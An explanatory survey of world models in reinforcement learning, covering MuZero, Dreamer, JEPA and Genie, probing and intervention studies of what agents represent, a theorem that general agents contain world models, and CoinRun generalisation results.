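The predicted reward should match the reward in the stored game. The predicted value should match the final result in a board game, or in Atari, the rewards of the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. The policy should match the share of tries the search gave each action at that point in the game. Gradient descent adjusts all three functions together, so a mistake about the value five steps ahead also changes how h encodes the first position.

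MuZero never has to reconstruct the screen or board from its hidden state. For each step of an Atari game, its training targets are a reward, a value and at most 18 action probabilities, whereas a single frame at the size it uses contains 27,648 numbers. The hidden state can leave out a decorative background that never affects the score. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed it this way because earlier model-based agents had used most of their capacity to model images and had fallen behind model-free agents on Atari.

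Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as having no knowledge of the game rules. This is true of its search, except that it receives the list of legal moves at the root of the tree. Deeper in the tree it has no such list and can even search past the end of a game. This works because the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games, and is trained to keep predicting the same value once a game has ended. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero and MuZero on Go, Othello and Atari, describes their training as the same cycle of self-play and optimisation.

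MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. On 57 Atari games, it reached a median of 2,041% of human performance, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time. It beat R2D2 on 42 of the games. It trained on 20 billion frames per game to get these results. A version that re-ran its search on past play to get new training targets reached a median of 731% with 200 million frames per game, as many as DQN used.

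Searching during play helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, it kept improving when the researchers gave it ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training, and it did as well as a search that used the real rules. In Atari, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. MuZero played well even with a single simulation, when it just followed its policy. But search also mattered during training. When the researchers gave the same network a Q-learning objective and no search, it learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

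### How a wrong model can give the right value

A model that ignores most of the screen can still be good enough for planning. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise account of when. It uses the *Bellman update*, which takes a guess v about the value of every state and improves it by looking one step ahead:

new value of s = average of [r + γ v(s′)]

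The average is over the actions the policy might take and the states s′ that might follow. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and set of value guesses if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and value guess.

Suppose a shot in Breakout is equally likely to hit a red brick or a yellow one. Either way the reward is 1 and the next state is worth 5, so with a discount of 0.9 the update gives 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A model that always predicts the red brick also gives 5.5, so its error about the bricks doesn't affect planning. Now suppose the agent changes its strategy, so that the state after a red brick is worth only 3 while the state after a yellow one is still worth 5. The average is 4, so the true update is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, but the model gives 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 and its error now affects planning.

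Whether a model is value equivalent therefore depends on which policies and values the designer includes, and fewer wrong models qualify as more are included. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm and colleagues extended the idea from single updates to the complete values of policies. They also showed that reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss reduces the error in those values. This result doesn't show how close a trained MuZero comes to proper value equivalence, or for which policies.

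He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts rewards. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down, and 20 on Breakout. They then gave the learned model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the total those actions produced in the real game.

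For the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead but got steadily worse further ahead, even within the number of steps covered in training. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) and found that the errors grew as the agent became less likely to choose a sequence. Models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies the same agent developed later, except in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps. Searching a model for longer won't find a better policy if the model's predictions don't show that the policy is better.

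He and colleagues tested how this affects planning by removing the learned policy's influence from the search, so that it explored all actions evenly. They estimated values by continuing the game with random actions inside the model. Such a search can find good moves by itself when it uses the real game instead of a model. With the learned model, it worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they put the policy back, planning brought limited gains over the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and none in Breakout. They concluded that the policy not only saves time but also keeps the search among actions the agent has often taken, where the model is accurate.

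This happens because stored games contain only the consequences of actions that some version of the agent chose. He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model may be less useful for planning than for giving the network a richer way to compute its values and policy. Their result, which comes from three simple tasks at a far smaller scale than DeepMind's, does not extend to every game. In Go, the learned model still worked well in searches a hundred times longer than those it had trained with. But a strong policy also guided those searches, so they don't show that the model could evaluate moves that MuZero would never consider.

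### Dreamer: practising inside the model

Dreamer, a series of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, differs from MuZero in what its model must predict and in how it uses the model. Dreamer compresses each screen into a compact state, and a decoder has to redraw the screen from that state. At each step, a recurrent network computes the state twice, first as a forecast from the previous state and action alone, and then using the new screen as well. Training makes the forecast closer to the second version, so that the network learns to keep predicting states without seeing any screens.

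The policy then learns from imagined sequences. Dreamer starts from a state in its stored experience, lets the policy choose an action, runs the forecast to get the next state and a predicted reward, and repeats. If it begins with 1,000 stored states and imagines 15 steps from each, the policy gets 15,000 steps of practice without further play. This doesn't require the decoder, because the policy works on the compact states. In the real game, Dreamer follows its policy directly, whereas MuZero searches before every move.

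Because Dreamer is trained to redraw the screen, it can learn even when the score never changes, as in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. A paper by He and colleagues suggests that this richer signal may help a model generalise when data are scarce. The drawback is the same as for Gregor and colleagues' image predictions, since much of the model's capacity goes to irrelevant detail. Practising inside the model is also risky, because if the model wrongly predicts a reward for some action, the policy learns to take that action, and only real play can reveal the mistake.

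Minecraft became the best-known test of this approach. A player who wants a diamond has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better one, smelt iron for a third, and then find a diamond deep underground. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, learned to do this through its own play, with no human examples, though its designers broke the problem up by rewarding it for each new item along the way. Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned from recordings of human players and did not play the game during training. It practised only inside its model, so it could not correct the model by experimenting in the game. When the researchers put it into the real game, it reached a diamond in only a small share of its attempts.

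### JEPA: predicting representations

In a JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), the model predicts neither pixels nor rewards. Yann LeCun set out the design in 2022 as part of a route to human-level intelligence. An encoder h turns the present observation into a representation, and a predictor f has to produce the representation of the next one. With actions included, the loss is

L = average of ‖f(h(xₜ), aₜ) − h(xₜ₊₁)‖²

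where xₜ is the observation, aₜ the action, and the double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers. When leaves move in the wind, the model does not have to predict the position of each one, because the encoder can leave that out.

If the encoder outputs zeros for every picture, the predictor can output zeros too, and the error is zero even though the representation contains no information. This is called *collapse*. MuZero is partly protected because a constant state cannot predict different rewards and values, but that protection disappears if every reward is the same. Models without rewards need another remedy, and *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) lists several. A designer can require the model to reconstruct the observation, as Dreamer does, train it to tell matching pairs of observations from mismatched ones, or add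 a penalty when representations become too alike.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learns from video by predicting the representations of parts that the training program has hidden. The target representations come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, similar to DQN's target network, that the loss cannot adjust directly. Meta then trained a second predictor on recordings of a robot arm so that the model could also take account of actions. To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted outcome has a similar representation. Neither training nor planning uses a reward, and the same model can serve many goals. However, planning depends on what the representation retains, so the program cannot guide the arm to a small object if the encoder has discarded its position.

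### Simulators that people and agents can enter

DeepMind's Genie models are world models in the second sense. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a system that turns a text description into a scene that a user can move through, at 24 frames per second and 720p. The system generates each frame from the description, the frames so far and the user's latest action. It stores no map or three-dimensional model of the scene. If a user turns away from a tree and then turns back, the tree is still there only because the network uses the earlier frames.

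Genie 3 builds each new frame on frames it has already generated, so small errors accumulate, and it has only a fraction of a second to take a growing history into account. This makes it difficult to keep the world consistent. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report that scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reaches back as far as one minute, or 1,440 frames. They also tested Genie 3 with SIMA, a DeepMind agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds. SIMA had a goal and sent movement commands to Genie 3, which generated what came next without being told the goal. Their post shows the agent at work but gives no success rates.

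Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, it also produces sound, and users can change the weather or add characters by typing while the scene runs. It relies on Gemini Omni to keep scenes close to the look and behaviour of the real world, and on other Gemini language models for reasoning that helps keep events coherent. In a robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon split a task into written steps, and Genie 4 turned them into video as it went along. Because a language model supplied part of the knowledge about what should happen next, a convincing sequence from this setup is weak evidence about what the video model has learned by itself.

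Sources differ on how long Genie 4 can run. Google DeepMind gives a few minutes of continuous interaction. The Indian Express reported that a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3. When the model opened to subscribers on 18 November, Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始* (2026) put continuous use at about one minute and reported that Genie 3 now allowed up to three minutes. Some of these figures may be limits of the service and others of the model, but all are short for an agent learning a long task.

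DeepMind also acknowledges that details and objects can shift or disappear, particularly in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around. Interactions between several independent characters remain difficult to simulate, real places are not reproduced perfectly, and text is often legible only if the user's description included it. Shifts and disappearances are the most serious of these problems for training agents, because a robot that learns in a world where a cup can vanish from a shelf may learn that there is no point in going back for it. Realistic images also don't show whether the physics is right. Checking that would take measurements like those researchers have begun to make on smaller models.

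### What the predictors contain

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two models that agents use to practice Atari games. IRIS represents each frame as 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512 and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. DIAMOND generates each new frame by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. Zhang ran both models on 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong and trained probes to recover the positions of the ball and paddles, taking the true positions from the console's memory.

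The probes' scores are R² values, where 1 means perfect recovery, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with a score of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND. The same kind of probe scored −1.21 on an untrained model and −1.31 on the raw pixels, so both models had made the ball much easier to locate. The scores for its vertical position were lower (0.58 and 0.57). In Pong, which has no bricks to complicate the task, the scores for the ball were at least 0.95.

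Some of the high probe scores are uninformative. The probes recovered Breakout's paddle and game score almost perfectly from both models, but also from the raw pixels. In IRIS, the tokens already contained most of the information about the ball (a probe score of 0.83) before the transformer made any predictions. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles movement instead, which a probe on single frames cannot test.

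Zhang also intervened on IRIS by shifting its activity along the direction a probe found. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses the information. The evidence is weaker than it seems because Zhang reports no comparison with shifts in random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to where the shift implied. The changes for the ball were very small, about a sixteenth of those for the paddle.

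Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested movement. They call a model faithful if its hidden state preserves everything about the true state, and if predicting a step gives the same result as taking that step in the real environment and encoding what follows. To measure the second condition, they had a model predict a whole sequence from its own outputs and compared each predicted state with the one it formed when it was given the real frames. They call the score latent rollout consistency, and a faithful model would score 100% no matter how many steps ahead it predicted.

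They tested DreamerV3, a JEPA called LeWM, and TD-MPC2, which, like MuZero, learns from rewards and values without reconstructing the screen image. The tasks were deliberately simple: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. The test sequences came from random actions, so the models had to predict the results of behaviour unlike a trained agent's, the condition in which He and colleagues had found MuZero weakest.

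TD-MPC2 could earn high reward even when its model predicted very poorly. On the cart task, it earned 878 points when it received the true positions and velocities, and its consistency after 30 steps was 83%. A version that saw one frame plus the true velocities earned 865 points with a consistency of only 5%. LeWM's predictions from pixels were 97% consistent after ten steps, but it earned only 151 points. LeWM has no trained policy to fall back on and chooses actions by planning with its model, and swinging up the pole takes longer than its predictions stayed consistent.

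Velocity was one weak point. Probes recovered positions well from all three models but velocities less well, especially when the models had learned from pixels. Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's consistency after ten steps from 30% to 81% and also helped LeWM, but it did not help DreamerV3. In another experiment, LeWM received the full state of the cart and pole, scrambled with a reversible formula so that no information was lost. It still solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two. Even with complete information, the model had to find a form of it in which the dynamics were easy to learn.

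These results fit with Zhang's, although the two studies used different models and tasks. Both found that positions are easy to recover but that models have trouble carrying the state forward in time. According to the newer paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. This slightly overstates the result, because a version of LeWM that the researchers built to receive the true state directly was 99.9% consistent after 30 steps and earned 757 points. The claim is much more accurate for models that learn from pixels. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their findings as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and they leave open how far the findings apply to more complex environments. They also excluded video generators such as Genie.

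Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer two possible explanations for how TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 succeed despite such inaccurate predictions. Training on reward may let an agent find shortcuts that work for only one task, or the policy and value networks may have learned enough about the dynamics to make up for the explicit model's errors.

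## What agents know without being given a model

If a policy can make up for a faulty model, perhaps an agent needs no model at all. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took roughly this position in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), which proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that has to avoid a chair can look at the chair, whereas a stored map of the room goes out of date when somebody moves the furniture. Brooks expected intelligent behaviour to come from loops between sensing and acting, with no explicit representation of the world.

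Many model-free RL agents perform well although their designers build in no predictor. This appears to show that an agent can do without a model, but the network could learn in training what a predictor would have supplied. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as a model.

### Two definitions of a model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model by what a network's internal activity contains. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into commands for the motors. If a simple function of the network's activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan, the network contains a model of the room. In symbols,

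g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

where w is the real room, α is the camera, f is the network up to the layer in question, g is the probe, and φ is the simplification that turns a room into a floor plan. Reading the activity has to give the same answer as looking at the room and drawing the plan. Both g and φ must be simple, because a complicated enough g could work out the floor plan by itself.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. A model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read it from the raw input. The paddle in Zhang's study of Breakout fails this test, because probes recovered its position almost perfectly from the pixels. A model is *emergent* only if no simple function can read it from the output either. The position represented inside Banino's grid network is not emergent, because the network had to report it. A model is *causal* if it helps determine what the network does.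 Li and colleagues illustrate this with a 2017 network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at 1 made the network write favourable text, and fixing it at 0 made the text unfavourable.

This definition covers only the present state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to later work. So a network that tracks the ball in Breakout can contain a model even if it has no information about how the ball will bounce.

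*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition of a world model, as an approximation of the *transition function* P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent could plan with such a model, but the paper infers the model from the agent's choices, so it need not correspond to any particular activity in the network.

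### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues point out that a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller always responds to the same state with the same action. This is also true of a controller that takes the same action in every state, so the theorem does not prove that anything able to control a system must be a model of it, although researchers have often cited it as proof. Richens and colleagues base their own theorem on what an agent can achieve.

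The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always observes the complete state. Many games do not meet these conditions. In chess, a captured piece never comes back, so some positions are out of reach for the rest of the game.

The agent is *goal-conditioned*, meaning it receives a goal along with its observations and chooses its action based on both. It always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. DQN is not goal-conditioned because it has one built-in objective and does not accept others.

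A goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes many steps in the right order, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair will fail with the chance that it won't find an engineer.

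The agent can be imperfect. Its *failure rate* δ (delta) measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must reach it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes that the same δ holds for every goal up to depth n.

Under these conditions, anyone who can query the policy can work out every transition probability P to within

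error ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an action succeeds half the time (P = 0.5) and the agent has no failures (δ = 0), the numerator is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. For goals of depth 51, the denominator is 50, so the error is at most √0.01 = 0.1. For goals of depth 201, the error is at most √0.0025 = 0.05. Halving the error takes about four times the depth.

A high failure rate loosens the bound but does not remove it. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may reach goals only a tenth as often as the best agent, needs a depth of 501 to guarantee the same error of 0.1. Rare events are a bigger problem for the guarantee. If P is 0.001 and the agent has no failures at depth 51, the error can be as large as 0.0063, over six times the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy every premise.

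### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 60% of the time. The agent's goal is to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt, and to satisfy one of two conditions: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. The agent must choose a condition with its first action, for example by stepping left for "at most k" and right for "more than k". It can't influence the result after that, so its first step shows which outcome its policy favours.

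If k is 5, the chance of at most five openings is 37% and the chance of more than five is 63%, so a perfect agent steps right. If k is 6, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it steps left. Because the agent switches at 6, the estimated probability that the door opens is 6/10 = 0.6. More attempts give a finer estimate but require a deeper goal, and ten attempts already require a depth of 21.

An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but δ limits how far off it can be. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the worse bet as long as that bet's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It can therefore switch at 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate lies between 0.5 and 0.7. At k = 4, the worse bet succeeds only 17% of the time, against 83% for the better one, so choosing the worse bet would break the assumption.

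By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals must all be achieved immediately after its first action, even a perfect agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. If two buttons are equally likely to open a door, pressing either one is the best choice, whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. The agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely it is to succeed. Brooks's claim therefore still holds for agents that pursue only immediate results.

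### Random choices and hidden states

Two of the theorem's assumptions often fail in practice, because many RL agents choose partly at random and few see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, do at least half as well as the best agent, and reveal nothing about the door. The error bound is also higher for these agents. With P = 0.5, no failures and 25 attempts (a depth of 51), it is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

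Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. In the original proof, "exactly five openings in ten attempts" covers 252 different orders of success and failure. In the new proof, the agent chooses between just two sequences, such as one opening or three failures in a row. If a perfect agent bets on the single opening, P must be at least (1 − P)³, so P is at least 0.318. If it then prefers two failures in a row to one opening, P can be at most 0.382. As the depth increases, these queries narrow the range faster than the original ones.

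The extension to partial observation is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which then cannot tell whether it has reached the door. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and try it the required number of times, so wandering is as good as any other way to carry out the bet. The agent uses its knowledge only in its first step. Cifuentes explains that this works because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

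That limits what we can learn from the extension about robots and other agents with cameras. Designers usually judge such agents by what sensors can detect, and it is still unknown which parts of the environment an agent must know to reach goals judged this way.

### Information that the agent may not use

The main objection to the theorem is that a person may be able to recover information from a policy that the agent never represents or uses. For example, an agent could rely on a huge table that lists the right first step for every bet about the door. An observer could calculate the door's probability from the table, but the agent would only be looking up answers. Li and colleagues make the same point about noughts and crosses, where a program could predict every position from a list of past moves. They see little use in calling such a list a model of the game.

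Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but doesn't show whether the agent plans with that model or what the agent can be said to know. They do claim that the theorem rules out a model-free route to general agents. This is true in the sense that the policy has to get the information somehow, but that doesn't mean designers should build in an explicit model, since ordinary model-free training might supply the information just as well.

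The objection is weaker for the bets themselves, because a network that stored only the point at which to switch would have stored the probability in another form. A table is also unrealistic for large environments. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no network could store a separate answer for each, so it has to use some regularity in the answers. The transition function is one such regularity, but the theorem doesn't prove that training will lead the network to learn that one.

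The paper's experiment also leaves open what a model-free agent would contain, because the agents it tested were model-based. The researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it. They then estimated the transition probabilities from each agent's choices alone. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 with the least training to 0.034 with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about δ, so it works under weaker conditions than the proof assumes. This shows that the method can recover a model known to be there. Finding out what model-free agents contain takes probes and interventions on agents that have no such component.

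### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. The agent's design, DRC, came from DeepMind in 2019 and contains no world model. It has three recurrent layers that run three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, so researchers know where to look for information about a given square.

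The agent had trained on 250 million moves. Earlier work had found that it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, as a planner would. Such behaviour could also come from learned rules of thumb, so Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves. They counted the agent as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used those evaluations to choose what to do.

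The researchers trained linear probes to read two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Both facts concern the future, so the researchers could label them only after the agent had finished the puzzle. Probes did far better when reading the agent's activity than when reading the board itself, although each used only the 32 numbers for one square. Giving them the eight neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the agent seems to store its plan square by square.

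When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one puzzle, the first path took a box down into a corridor, where the agent would have blocked its own way to another box. A few rounds of computation later, the arrows followed a longer route that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves with steadily increasing accuracy, as we would expect if the agent was still improving its plan.

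To find out whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues made two sets of 200 puzzles. In one set the agent could take a short or a long route, and in the other it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and an arrow to the square where the long route began. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent then solved the puzzle using the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random directions of similar size.

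| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions worked better in every layer, and the difference was largest for the box's route in the third layer. Results for the random directions varied widely, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points for the agent's route, so the exact size of some gaps is uncertain. Still, this is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the agent carried out the altered plan over a whole puzzle.

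The researchers found further evidence for this in copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million moves of training. The copies from which the probes could read plans well were also the ones that benefited from extra time.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which the agent replaced a bad path with a better one. The probes recovered only what the agent intended to do and where the boxes would go as a result, not the effect of every possible action. The study therefore doesn't show that the agent has a world model in Richens's sense.

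*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later analysed the same type of network in more detail. It reports that many of the network's channels, each of which holds one number per square, directly represent a tendency to move in a certain direction, either soon or later on. It also examines the filters that connect neighbouring squares, to work out how the network builds its plan. This gives a more mechanical account of the arrows that Bush's probes had read.

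Sokoban and DRC suit each other because pushing a box affects only nearby squares, and DRC has a place for each square and time to compute before it moves. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Chess concepts and remembered maps

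AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) investigated whether its network also represented concepts that human players use. They took concepts such as material balance, king safety and threats, many of them from the chess program Stockfish, and trained probes to recover them from each layer at different points in training. The probes recovered many of the concepts from the trained network, and a large share appeared during a fairly short period early in training.

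Some of these concepts are more informative than others. Material balance is a weighted count of the pieces, which a linear probe can calculate from the board, so it would not qualify as learned under Li's definition. A threat of checkmate depends on how several pieces work together, so finding it in the network is better evidence that the network has computed something. The study relied on probes, so it could not establish how far AlphaZero's moves depended on any of the concepts.

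Schut and colleagues (2023) then looked for knowledge that human players lack, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. They searched for directions in the network's activity that separated the move sequences AlphaZero's search preferred from inferior ones. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the network could learn the concept it represented from examples, and if the concept was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

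Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, and then tried new ones. All four did better the second time. This suggests that the directions corresponded to something a person could learn, although four players are a small sample and some of the improvement may reflect practice with this style of puzzle. The concepts were hard to put into words, so the researchers had to teach them by example.

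Some of the clearest evidence that agents form maps comes from blind agents. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans and colleagues used RL to train agents to reach a given point in a simulated building. The agents could sense how far they had moved and turned, but had no camera or map. They reached the goal about 95% of the time in unfamiliar buildings, partly by following walls. Some units in their memory came to signal collisions, even though the agents had no collision sensor.

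The researchers recorded an agent's memory at the end of a journey and gave it to a second agent making the same journey. The second agent took shorter routes than one that started with an empty memory. A separate network could also draw a rough plan of the building's free space from the recorded memory. The plan left out some of the detours the first agent made while exploring, which fits the earlier finding that an agent trained with reward tends to keep information it needs for its task.

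The result shows that the memory contained enough spatial information to act on. The first agent might not have taken the same shortcuts, though, because the researchers trained the second one to use the memory. The agents' training had never required them to output a map, so this model is emergent in Li's sense. It is also difficult to reconcile with a strong reading of Brooks, because an agent with no sight cannot perceive a wall on the other side of the building and has to keep some record of what it has encountered.

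### Good predictions from an incoherent model

Researchers have asked the same questions about transformers trained on recorded sequences. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained one, known as Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of moves from the board game Othello. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Probes of the network's internal activity could still recover which squares were empty and which colour occupied the others. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board.

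Othello-GPT therefore had a causal model of the board, but Li and colleagues note that later investigations found it also used brittle rules of thumb. They suggest that many networks may combine a partial world model with such shortcuts.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested how coherent such models are. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The transformers almost always proposed a legal next turn, and they could direct a driver between most pairs of intersections. The researchers then checked whether these answers fit any single map. If two routes lead to the same intersection, for example, the same turns must be possible afterwards, but the transformers often treated such routes differently.

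When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the answers, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which crossed other streets in impossible directions. Forced detours also revealed the problem. A transformer trained on the shortest routes often could not recover after an unexpected turn, while one trained on random journeys coped much better and implied a more accurate map. Both were highly accurate on ordinary journeys, so testing only those had not shown the difference.

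The transformers' ability to reach many destinations without a coherent map is consistent with the theorem about general agents. A request to reach one destination has a depth of 1, and the theorem offers no useful bound at that depth. It would apply to a system that could reliably visit long lists of places in a required order. The transformers' failures after a detour suggest that they would struggle with such a task.

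*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a second study by Vafa and colleagues (2025), trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict each planet's next position very accurately. Newton's law of gravity explains such orbits with a single formula for the force between two bodies, so the researchers adapted the transformer to predict that force. Its predictions did not follow Newton's law. When the researchers searched for formulas that matched the predictions, they found a different one for each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense. The transformer had apparently learned to predict orbits without relying on a general law of gravity.

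None of these networks was an RL agent. They learned from recorded sequences and could never try a turn during training and find the street closed. Their failures show that a network can predict accurately without a coherent model, but not how often this happens in agents that learn by acting. An RL agent that relies on an imaginary street will lose reward, and training can use that loss to correct the mistake.

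That correction is limited to what the agent experiences, however. An agent that always takes the same few routes will not discover its errors about the rest of the city. Similarly, MuZero's model was least accurate for actions its policy rarely chose. The advantage of random journeys in the taxi study suggests that the range of experience matters as well as the training method. For an RL agent, that range depends on the goals its designers set and on how widely it explores.

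## What happens when the world changes

Researchers change the environment after training to find errors that the agent's own experience never corrected. Their findings depend on how much the new environment differs from the old one.

Suppose a program generates video game levels at random, and an agent trains on 500 of them. Its score on those 500 levels measures its skill in the training environment. Its score on other levels from the same program measures its skill in new examples of the same kind. If the programmers then alter the program so that it produces levels it could never have produced before, the agent's score measures its skill in a new kind of environment. The *generalisation gap* compares familiar levels with new ones of the same kind:

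gap = average score on training levels − average score on new levels from the same program

An agent that completes 99% of its training levels and 67% of new ones has a generalization gap of 32 percentage points. No single number can measure generalization to new kinds of environment, because there are countless ways to change a game and each experiment covers only a few.

### New levels of a familiar game

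DeepMind tested each DQN network on the game it had practised, so we can learn little about generalisation from the Atari scores. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure generalisation. The player starts at the far left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a seed number, so the number of possible levels is practically unlimited.

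The OpenAI researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on a new level every time. All the agents had the same amount of practice. The researchers also compared DQN's convolutional design with a deeper one from IMPALA, a later DeepMind system. The percentages are the share of levels that the agents completed.

| Number of training levels | DQN design, training levels | DQN design, new levels | IMPALA design, training levels | IMPALA design, new levels |
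|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 100 levels, both designs completed two-thirds of the new levels, so they had learned some general running and jumping. The rest of their skill depended on the particular levels they had trained on. An agent can jump at the right moment because it sees a pit ahead or because it recognises a cloud that happens to hang over the pit, and it gets the same reward either way. The cloud stops being useful when there are thousands of training levels, because it hangs over a pit in some and over solid ground in others.

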